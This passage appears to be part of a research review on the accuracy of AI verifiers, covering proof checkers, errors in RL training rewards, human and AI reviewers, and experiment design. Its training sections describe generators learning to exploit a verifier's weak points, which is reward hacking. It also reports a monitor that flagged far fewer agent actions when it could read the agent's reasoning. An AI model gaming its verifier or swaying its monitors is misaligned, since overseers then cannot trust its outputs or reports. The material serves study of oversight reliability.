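A newer open-source proof system had a much better record. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 18 research projects proposed by experts. With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, the system wrote 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, all of which the experts upheld.

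An and colleagues call this a false positive rate of 0 out of 17, but the 17 are all the accepted proofs, not the wrong ones. With no errors in 17, up to 16% of accepted proofs could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is larger, because QED solved only five projects and several of the 17 are probably proofs of the same result. The record looks stronger when measured against wrong proofs. If the 197 rejected candidates were all wrong, a verifier that passed 22% of wrong proofs, as Aletheia's did in the best case, would have accepted about 43 of them.

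QED's verifier is not given the prover's working. It compares the problem statement with the original word for word, checks the citations, and then goes through the reasoning step by step. In early versions, the same model wrote and checked the proofs in separate calls, and An and colleagues saw more proofs wrongly accepted. The difference from Aletheia could be due to any of these features, to the newer model, or to the experts who proposed the problems being able to say what they meant. The word-for-word comparison would not have prevented most of the unintended readings of Erdős's problems, because the wording had not changed.

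The largest release so far came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three for errors within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), and another 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). These figures are a minimum, because they include only errors found in the first four days. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in the formal language Lean, which rules out gaps in the reasoning. But as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and a mismatch of this kind is how most of Aletheia's valid proofs went wrong.

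Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems. *OEIS Open* (2026) criticizes reports of AI solving open problems for usually omitting this number. Without it, readers can't tell how rare correct answers were among those the verifier chose from.

Reports like these show errors that a neatly designed test would never contain, and how much work those errors cause. Feng and colleagues spent the most time finding earlier solutions and working out what a problem was supposed to mean, not checking proofs. But such reports can't show what caused an improvement, because nothing stayed the same between Aletheia and QED. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns that records of AI work on open problems are "not exchangeable trials", because they were checked in different ways.

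### Random errors in training

When a verifier's verdicts serve as the reward in training, its mistakes also change the generator. Gupta and Joshi give the fullest account of this, in a review of 58 studies published up to September 2026.

In the standard method, called GRPO, the generator answers each question several times, and training reinforces the answers that earn more than the group's average. If the verifier's mistakes are otherwise random, correct answers earn β on average and wrong ones earn α (as before, the shares of each that it accepts), so the strength of the training signal is

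J = β − α

The MATH-500 error rates given near the start yield a J of 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the LLM verifier, which accepted a third of wrong answers. Theory predicts that random errors only slow learning when J is above zero, but that the generator learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative.

Some generators tolerate a surprising amount of random error in their training rewards. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with reversed rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. Llama 3.1 8B's training collapsed when rewards were reversed on only 30% of questions, even though J was still 0.4.

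At the same J, wrongful acceptances harm training more than wrongful rejections do. In programming experiments with J held at 0.3, the trained generator scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 with no added errors. Wrongful rejections still harm training because correct answers go unrewarded. Correcting the wrongful rejections of one rule-based checker raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

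### Ordinary and selected errors

The two kinds of mistake differ much more when wrongful acceptances follow a pattern the generator can learn. In a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier rewarded a feature unrelated to correctness. The generator learned to produce that feature, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. The generator did not learn to exploit another faulty rule that applied only half the time.

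A verifier's error rate measured before training goes out of date as training changes what the generator writes. Suppose a verifier accepts 10 out of 1,000 wrong outputs, all of one rare kind, for an error rate of 1% on wrong outputs. Training rewards those 10 and none of the other 990. If the verifier's rules stay the same and each round of training doubles the odds that a wrong output is of the rare kind, the verifier will accept 56% of wrong outputs after seven rounds and 91% after ten.

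A verifier's error rate can therefore be higher during training than on ordinary outputs, because a generator rewarded for approval tends to find the verifier's weak points. The generator has to come across a verifier error by chance before training can reinforce it, and is most likely to settle on one when honest success is rare. With one judge, training collapsed in five of ten otherwise identical runs, so a single safe run is weak evidence that a verifier is safe to train against.

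A verifier can accept some wrong outputs without harming training. In one set of programming exercises, weak tests let wrong programs through and raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems barely changed. The generator did not exploit the weak tests more often as training went on.

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test only roughly predicts how well a generator trained with it will perform. In one comparison, judges with accuracy of 81% or less left the generator worse than it started, while those with at least 92% improved it. But another verifier was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker and raised the trained generator's score by only 0.8 points more than the checker did.

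Aletheia's errors probably fall between ordinary errors and errors selected for passing a verifier. Its agent revised proofs after its own verifier had checked them, which gave flawed proofs more chances to pass, much like resampling until a check succeeds. But the agent was not trained on the verifier's verdicts.

### Are the errors in a batch independent?

GRPO compares several answers to the same question, and averaging over them should reduce the effect of any one mistaken verdict. This works well only if the mistakes are independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) found that they are not. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, answered nearly 25,000 mathematics questions eight times each, and rule-based verifiers scored the answers. The verifiers' errors on answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53.

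Eight answers are equivalent to 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.70, independent answers by the formula that reduced Kohli's nine judges to about two votes. Larger groups would hardly help, because the equivalent number can't exceed 1/0.53, or about 1.9.

Notation is one likely cause, because eight answers to the same question often take the same form, and a checker that can't parse that form gets them all wrong. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots and 0.47 for fractions, but close to zero for answers with units. Differences in difficulty between questions could also produce clustering, even if the errors on each question are independent. Xin does not separate these explanations, and the result does not cover LLM verifiers.

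Clustered errors can harm training less than scattered ones. If a checker rejects all eight answers to a question because of their notation, they earn the same reward, so the generator learns nothing from the question but isn't pushed toward wrong answers. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing only 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

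### Which corrections work

Most corrections target one kind of error. The table gives results from Gupta and Joshi's review.

| Correction | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a small model to review the rule-based checker's rejections | Score rose by 2.6 to 2.8 points, for 6% more time per training step | The small model's own wrongful acceptances are unknown |
| Adjust training for the estimated rate of wrongful rejection | Score of 31.2 instead of 20.4 when rejections depended on format; gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers | Fails when the reference answers repeat the generator's own mistakes |
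| Repair the 18 worst sets of programming tests | Removed about half of the expected wrongful acceptances | Covers only the tests that someone audits |
| Retrain a judge on inputs that had fooled it | Prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge | A new search still found inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time |
| Replace the verifier with a trusted check on some training steps | One step in ten turned a standstill into a delay; one in two prevented collapse | The generator kept producing the rewarded feature |

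The remedies in the first two rows are for wrongful rejections, which are easier to correct because a developer can send a sample of the rejected answers to a better verifier. The remedies in the last two rows are for learned exploitation, and neither removed it. Wrong reference answers are a separate problem, and only rechecking them worked.

This evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Nobody had yet run comparable training experiments on agents, whose work is harder to verify.

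### People who have seen the AI's answer

Many developers rely on a person to catch what the automatic verifier misses. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this with help from an AI. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, signs of deception in an AI's behaviour, and dangerous plans for robots.

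Some participants worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In a third condition, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. The results below are for committees of three, with the most common answer among the members taken as the committee's answer.

| Help | Accuracy on all items, without and with help | Accuracy on items the AI got wrong, without and with help | Change on items the AI got right |
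|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers from Sonnet | 62.5%, 61.7% | 36.7%, 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Parts filled in by Gemini | 62.5%, 64.5% | 36.2%, 21.8% | +11.5 points |

With help, people agreed with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. These two large changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, the committees corrected about 500 of the AI's mistakes without help and about 280 with it. For a developer who already has the AI's answer, those corrections are the main reason to ask a person.

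The same thing happened with dangerous plans. Committees without help recognised 89.7% of them, but those with help recognised only 81.2% and 84.9%. The committees with help were better at approving safe plans.

Showing people several suggested answers did not stop them from choosing the AI's first choice when it was wrong. On two of the datasets, Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another suggestion was right. People who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one in only 11% of these cases on one dataset and 16% on the other, although a random pick would have been right at least a third of the time. They could not see which answer was Sonnet's first choice, so either the answer itself or the rationale given for it must have appealed to them. In the Gemini condition, people often had little left to contribute. On cultural knowledge questions,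 Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts.

The comparison does not prove that the help caused the decline. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random. The AI's mistakes in the table come from separate runs of the models, some with web search, which the assistants did not have. A person may therefore have seen advice that differed from the answer used for scoring.

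Small faults in the data processing nearly changed the conclusion. On one dataset, a program discarded 25.8% of the answers from people working alone, because they had typed them in an unexpected format, but only 0.08% of the answers in the Gemini condition. This difference accounted for most of Gemini's apparent benefit on that dataset before the researchers noticed the problem and recovered the answers.

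People can still add to what the models get right, because their errors were less correlated with the models' errors (0.41) than the two models' errors were with each other (0.60). Someone who always knew whether to trust the committee or Sonnet could have reached 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But Shi and colleagues found no dependable rule for making that choice. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, and even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points lower than simply using the better of the two sources.

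### Help that leads to better checking

AI help can also improve human review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking debt claims that courts may grant because the defendant never responded. An assistant that cited the relevant documents cut errors by 62% on the balance owed, 47% on the date of the last payment and 48% on the debtor's address. It also shortened the review by about a quarter to a third. The results of the two studies may differ because reviewers can confirm these facts by reading the cited page, whereas a rationale for a judgement about deception gives them much less to check. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways.

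In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's requirements and assumptions helped people find errors sooner and made them more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

Reviewers may also notice a mistake and leave it in place. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. Yet they revised their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a wrong AI rating (21%) than after a correct one (17%).

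Automatic reviewers can be swayed as well. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, in one of its cybersecurity incidents, a monitor flagged about 1% of an agent's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for a verdict before showing them any advice, as Cecil and Freedman did with their medical experts. If the developer keeps the verdicts from before and after the advice, auditors can count how many mistakes the advice helped people find and how many correct judgements it led them to abandon.

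## What experiment would show a persistent floor

Most of the studies so far changed only one of the prompt, the procedure and the model, so a change nobody tried might have removed the errors that remained. An experiment that could show a floor would vary all three on the same outputs. It would also need labels accurate enough to rule out labeling mistakes as the source of the remaining errors.

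### Outputs whose truth is certain

The test should include real mistakes by current generators, because a verifier's error rate depends on which generator made the mistakes. Experts have to label these outputs and are sometimes wrong, so researchers should also include outputs whose correctness doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A program is proved wrong if a permitted input makes it give the wrong answer. A proof that passes a formal proof checker is valid, as long as the verifier under test judges the same formal statement. A planted error is also certain if the person who planted it can demonstrate it, for example by pointing to a figure that no longer matches the data.

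If the verifier's error rate levels off at 1% on the expert-labelled outputs but keeps falling on the outputs whose labels are certain, wrong expert labels are a likely explanation, though the two sets may also differ in difficulty. If it levels off on both sets, label errors can't explain the plateau on the outputs with certain labels.

The test needs correct outputs as well as wrong ones, so that researchers can measure wrongful rejections. They can cap the rate of wrongful rejections at, say, 5%, and count how many wrong outputs each verifier accepts under that cap. They can use voting thresholds or confidence scores to adjust each verifier to the cap.

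Experimenters should also record exactly what the verifier receives. Yin traced every entry in a catalogue of verification failures to the specification or the material supplied, not to the verifier itself. In one case, the verifier was never given the final answer it should have checked.

### Crossing prompts, evidence and models

A crossed design runs every output through every combination of prompt, procedure, evidence and model. Three prompts, two procedures, three levels of evidence and four models make 72 combinations. Running each combination three times on 3,000 outputs takes 648,000 verdicts, not counting extra calls within a procedure. Studies have come close to this size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) collected 413,562 verdicts on one benchmark. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a crossed study of only 40 items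 and 48 prompts used 245,760 calls to one model just to raise the repeats of each combination to 40.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains how to analyse such data with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variation in scores among its sources. Some of the variation comes from differences in strictness, where some prompts or models are harsher on everything. Variation also comes from prompts or models that rank the outputs differently, which may reflect a difference in the ability to tell right from wrong.

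Each combination has to be run more than once. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which used three runs, points out that with a single run the analysis can't separate chance from a real interaction between an output and a judge. It also shows that adding test items doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judges, so checking ten thousand outputs with two models reveals little about whether a third model would do better. According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), data from one judge and one prompt contain no variation from which to estimate the judge's own error.

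These methods measure how much verdicts vary, not how accurate they are. If every model accepts the same wrong proof under every prompt, the analysis attributes their agreement to the proof, just as it would if the proof were correct. Detecting the mistake requires a reliable label.

The experiment should vary the evidence given to the verifier separately from the model, because the evidence can matter more. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% when they checked claims without the source text, and between 77.5% and 79.5% when they had it.

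In one example, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had found did not give a figure. A judge given only this reply found no error in three runs. When it was also given the passages, it flagged the reply immediately, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. An experimenter who had only repeated the first call might have wrongly concluded that the judge could not detect this error.

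Extra text can also do harm. When Kumar and colleagues supplied a plausible but wrong document of the same length, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A study of evidence should include such a document to separate the effect of the right information from that of a longer prompt.

### Separate outputs for tuning, and a plateau defined in advance

Researchers should choose the prompts on one set of outputs and score them on another. Otherwise the prompt search can overfit to the test's particular errors, as probably happened when Naik and colleagues counted how many of 140 flawed proofs their twelve prompts could catch. Researchers should split the outputs by problem, so that all attempts at the same problem are in the same set.

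The experimenters should also define a plateau before they see the results. For example, they could require, with 95% confidence, that the rate of wrongful acceptances stays above 0.5% and that neither doubling the prompt search nor moving to the next model lowers it by more than 0.25 percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues recorded 83 testable predictions before their runs and tested 81. Of these, 50 went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met the standard they had set. Without this advance record, readers could not have known how often the underlying theory had failed.

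### From pattern to diagnosis

The crossed design makes it possible to ask which change removes each error.

| What removes the error | Likely cause | What to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same call | Chance | Too few repeats to tell a frequent error from a permanent one |
| New prompts, chosen on other outputs | Elicitation: the model had the ability but the old prompt did not draw on it | The benefit of extra calls, by repeating one prompt equally often |
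| Supplying evidence | Missing information | The effect of a longer prompt, by supplying irrelevant text |
| A stronger model, with all else unchanged | Too little ability | Greater strictness, by counting wrongful rejections |
| Blind relabelling | A fault in the test | Reviewers who have seen the verdict or the old label |
| None of these | A candidate floor for the range tried | Combinations that nobody tested |

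Some errors disappear only when two things change together. A weak model may be unable to use a file that a strong one would understand, so neither the file nor the strong model would help alone. Changing one thing at a time would leave such an error in the last row, which is the main reason to test every combination.

The experiment should vary the checking procedure separately from the model, because a new checking rule might have fixed some of the errors that remained after the change of model in Agent-as-a-Verifier.

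### How many outputs

A verifier that makes no mistakes on n wrong outputs may still have an error rate of about 3/n, because at that rate it would judge all n correctly about 5% of the time. If it judges 300 wrong outputs without a mistake, we can rule out an error rate above 1% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 3,000.

Showing that a rate is near 1% and not near zero takes a larger sample than 300. To measure 1% to within half a point, researchers need

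1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,520

wrong outputs. A generator that is right 98% of the time has to produce about 76,000 outputs to supply that many mistakes, and somebody has to find them.

The calculation assumes that the outputs are independent. Suppose the researchers use five wrong answers per problem, and the verifier's errors on answers to the same problem have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,520 answers are then equivalent to only about 507 independent ones, by the formula that reduced nine judges to about two votes. Using one wrong answer per problem avoids this reduction.

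Comparing two verifiers requires a different calculation, because only the outputs on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference in their error rates. If they disagree on 0.5% of outputs, it takes about 3,100 wrong outputs to measure that difference to within a quarter of a percentage point. A small study that finds no significant improvement therefore does not show that accuracy has plateaued. If the verifiers disagree on only ten outputs, one of them must be right on at least nine for the difference to be significant on a standard test.

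### How many repeats

An error that a verifier nearly always accepts can look like a blind spot.

| Share of calls that accept the error | Chance that 10 calls all accept it | Calls needed to bring this chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 14 |
| 95% | 60% | 59 |
| 97% | 74% | 99 |
| 99% | 90% | 299 |

These chances apply to one error at a time. If a test contains 100 errors and the verifier accepts each one 95% of the time, about five of them will pass all 59 calls. Researchers can avoid most of the calls by running ten on every wrong output, then making 59 new calls only on those that passed all ten.

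The ceiling on repeated checks is hard to estimate for the same reason. Han shows that two verdicts per error are enough to roughly estimate how strongly verdicts are correlated. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.30, the estimate was 0.27. But the errors that set the ceiling are the ones the verifier accepts every time, and a few repeats can't distinguish them from errors it accepts almost every time.

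Han simulated two cases with 4,000 wrong outputs each. In one, the verifier always accepts 10% of them. In the other, it accepts the same 10% on 97% of calls. If half of all outputs are right to begin with, repeated checks cannot raise reliability above 91% in the first case but can bring it close to 100% in the second.

After five calls, all 400 of these errors have passed every time in the first case, and about 343 have in the second. Some ordinary errors also pass all five calls. If they follow the distribution in Han's earlier example, they add roughly 180 to each count, making about 580 and 520. A slightly different assumption about the ordinary errors could explain that gap. After 50 calls, all 400 errors in the first case have still passed every time, compared with about 87 in the second, and hardly any ordinary errors remain. With 50 calls, Han's method recovered the right answers,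 10% in the first case and 0% in the second.

A developer who plans to run five checks doesn't need to know which case applies, because reliability after five checks is nearly the same in both. The ceiling matters to someone who plans dozens of checks, who will have to run dozens of repeats to measure it.

### Human labels and what an LLM auditor saves

Relabelling may be the most expensive part of the experiment. Suppose that a verifier accepts 15 of 1,500 outputs labelled wrong. Experts can recheck those 15 quickly. But the verifier also accepts about 1,425 of the 1,500 outputs labelled correct, and some of those labels may be wrong too. If the experts recheck a random 300 of these without seeing the labels or verdicts, and find no mistakes, up to 1% of the 1,425 could still be wrong. That would be about 14 hidden errors, nearly as many as the 15 recorded ones. To rule out more than two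 hidden errors with the same confidence, the experts would have to recheck about 900 outputs.

It is tempting to leave most of this work to another LLM and use human labels only to correct for its mistakes. If this auditor accepts a share β of correct outputs, a share α of wrong ones and a share q of all outputs, the share of outputs that are right is

p = (q − α) / (β − α)

Choi, Kuai and colleagues worked out how precise this estimate is. Let M be the number of verdicts from the auditor, and let people label n₁ correct and n₀ wrong outputs to measure β and α. The variance of the estimate is then approximately

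[q(1 − q)/M + p²β(1 − β)/n₁ + (1 − p)²α(1 − α)/n₀] / (β − α)²

Collecting more cheap verdicts reduces only the first term. The other two come from uncertainty about the auditor's error rates, and only more human labels reduce them. Choi, Kuai and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty a calibration floor. It limits how precisely researchers can measure a verifier's accuracy but doesn't limit how accurate the verifier can become.

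Eight models checked one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs. With this method, the auditor reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairs on a text benchmark and in none on a benchmark with images. In the best case, GPT-5.5 checking the small Llama 3.1 8B, 100 human labels used with the auditor were as informative as 145 used alone. When Claude Sonnet 5 checked GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, yet 100 labels were only as informative as 25 used alone. These figures also leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure α.

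Part of this poor result comes from the method, which uses human labels only to measure the auditor. Prediction-powered inference makes better use of them by averaging the auditor's verdicts over a large set, then correcting that average by the difference between human and auditor on a smaller, human-labelled set. With the best weighting, it never does worse than the human labels alone. Suppose that 90% of outputs are correct and the auditor is the verifier from the start, which accepts 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. With unlimited verdicts, 100 human labels are then as informative as 127 used alone under the first method, and as 226 under prediction-powered inference.

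Even so, there is a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method based on random sampling can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the auditor's verdicts and the truth. They then proved that r² is at most one half whenever the auditor agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right (and at least half the time). The auditor can therefore at most halve the number of human labels, however many verdicts it gives.

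For example, suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and an auditor rejects those 50 along with 50 correct answers. The auditor's verdicts are right 95% of the time, as often as the model's answers are. But half of its rejections are mistaken, and 100 human labels combined with its verdicts are only as informative as 190 labels alone. An auditor that accepted every answer would also be right 95% of the time, but it would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

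A test for an error floor usually falls under this theorem because it examines the strongest verifiers available. If a verifier's verdicts are right 98% of the time, an auditor must judge those verdicts with better than 98% accuracy to avoid the theorem's limit. An auditor that makes half as many mistakes as the verifier could reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four. Running a program or checking a formal proof can be that accurate, which is another reason to include tasks that can be checked in these ways.

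Actual savings have mostly been smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Dorner and colleagues found that simple right-or-wrong verdicts saved more than a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In a case study in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), 100 human labels combined with an LLM judge were worth 143 to 157 human labels alone. Intervals based on the judge alone were narrower but usually missed the true value.

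Researchers can also guide sampling with the confidence that a model states with each answer, which takes less effort to collect. Choi, Kuai and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers by stated confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 human labels, the typical error of the accuracy estimate was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. A simple random sample would need roughly a quarter more labels to match that precision. The method works even when the confidence scores are badly calibrated. Researchers could use the same method to sample cases where the verifier and the label agree.

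### Ten judges with the same evidence

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues carried out several parts of the design in a November 2026 fact-checking study, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, which followed the evidence for 293 claims from the search to the final verdict. The search selects up to eight passages, and a model decides whether they support the claim, refute it or give too little information. An ordinary program then checks the model's reply and changes some decisive verdicts to "not enough information".

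In the main test, the system searched small collections that held only passages the original annotators had used. One search retrieved the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong. In 56 of those cases, the model had returned a verdict after receiving the complete evidence, so better searching could not have fixed them.

Many of the errors were not failures of judgement either. The system answered "not enough information" on 33 claims even though it had complete evidence to support or refute them. The model itself abstained on 15, and the program overruled it on the other 18. For a claim that Labor Day could not honour workers' contributions, the model correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted the claim but gave "supported" as its verdict, so the program replaced the contradictory reply with an abstention. In another case, the word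 "declared" in a claim about the first coronavirus case in a county triggered a rule for checking quotations, which threw out a correct refutation. Changing the procedure could fix both errors without a better model.

To test whether such errors are specific to one model, Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same fixed sets of passages to ten models from eight families. Each model abstained on between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that had a decisive answer. On 26 of these claims, at least seven models abstained. Model size didn't help much. On real-world claims, Qwen models with 9, 27 and 122 billion parameters scored 72%, 68% and 66%.

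The experiment can't establish that this is a floor. Nobody checked whether the passages in this part of the study contained enough evidence, so some abstentions may have been right. The labels may also apply a different standard of proof from the model's. In the main test, four of the model's 15 abstentions concerned claims from satirical or fabricated news sites. The annotators treated the source as a refutation, while the model's stated reason for abstaining was that the passages didn't address whether the event had happened.

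Some of the shared errors could also be corrected. In 27 cases, across eight of the ten models, the model's verdict contradicted all of its own high-confidence assessments of the passages. Basing the verdict on those assessments would have given the right label in 19 of the 27.

Repeat runs are necessary even with randomness turned off. In the same study, Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same system twice, with settings meant to make its replies identical, and 20 of 293 verdicts changed. Accuracy moved by only one claim on each of the three sets because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. Many verdicts may therefore change between runs even when the overall score stays the same.

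When the same system had to search the whole of Wikipedia or large web archives, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. On the Wikipedia claims, nearly all the loss was on those labelled "not enough information", for which the model now gave definite verdicts. The model may have given verdicts that the evidence didn't support, or the larger collection may contain enough evidence to settle some of these claims, and only relabelling them could show which.

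The developers had used all 293 claims while building the system, and they decided how to analyze the errors after the runs. They also ran the single search and a search agent on 714 previously unused Wikipedia claims, but they traced errors through the system only for the original 293. Showing a persistent floor would require the same tracing on unseen outputs, with criteria fixed in advance.

### Consistency and ability

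In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a judge's sensitivity to wording from its ability to tell outputs apart. They used item response theory, another method from educational testing, which estimates each student's ability and how sharply each exam question distinguishes strong students from weak ones. They treated the outputs as the students and versions of a prompt as the questions. The versions differed only in typing errors, line breaks or a few synonyms.

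They computed two measures for each of seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompt consistency is how much the judge's measurements change between versions of the prompt. Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between outputs, and they treated 0.7 as acceptable. They interpreted inconsistency in a reliable judge as a problem with the prompt, and low reliability as a sign of a basic limitation of the model. These two problems correspond roughly to the elicitation and ability rows of the table above.

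No judge passed on every criterion. Reliability was lowest, at 0.34 to 0.53, for ratings of how understandable a conversational reply was, but that criterion had only two possible ratings, which leaves little room to distinguish outputs. On three other criteria for the same conversations, moving from a three-point to a five-point scale raised reliability from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95. Low reliability can therefore come from the scale rather than the model, so researchers should try other scales before concluding that a model's ability is limited.

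High reliability doesn't imply accuracy. On image-quality tasks, the model judges had reliability scores of 0.80 to 0.96, yet their ratings had almost no correlation with people's. Item response theory can help explain why verdicts vary, but the experiment still needs outputs whose correctness is known for certain.

### A floor for a stated class of verifiers

No finite experiment can show that all possible verifiers would fail. Even if some errors go undetected with every prompt, procedure, model and source of evidence in the experiment, and experts confirm the labels, a better verifier could still catch them. For any finite set of outputs, there is a program that gives every correct verdict, because a program could store the answers.

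A floor claim therefore has to name the class of verifiers it covers. For example, researchers might claim that wrongful acceptances on this kind of task stay above 0.5% for verifiers that use models released by December 2026, at most 100 calls per output, a prompt search of a given length and the listed files, with no more than 5% wrongful rejections. Other researchers can then test the claim with the next model. They should use new outputs as well as the surviving errors, because those errors were chosen for fooling every earlier verifier, and some did so partly by luck.

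Missing evidence is an exception, because it limits every verifier that reads the same record, however capable. If two runs of an agent leave identical records but only one saved the file, no verifier that reads only those records can reliably judge both runs correctly. One such pair is enough to prove that the record is insufficient. The floor disappears once the verifier can open the file.
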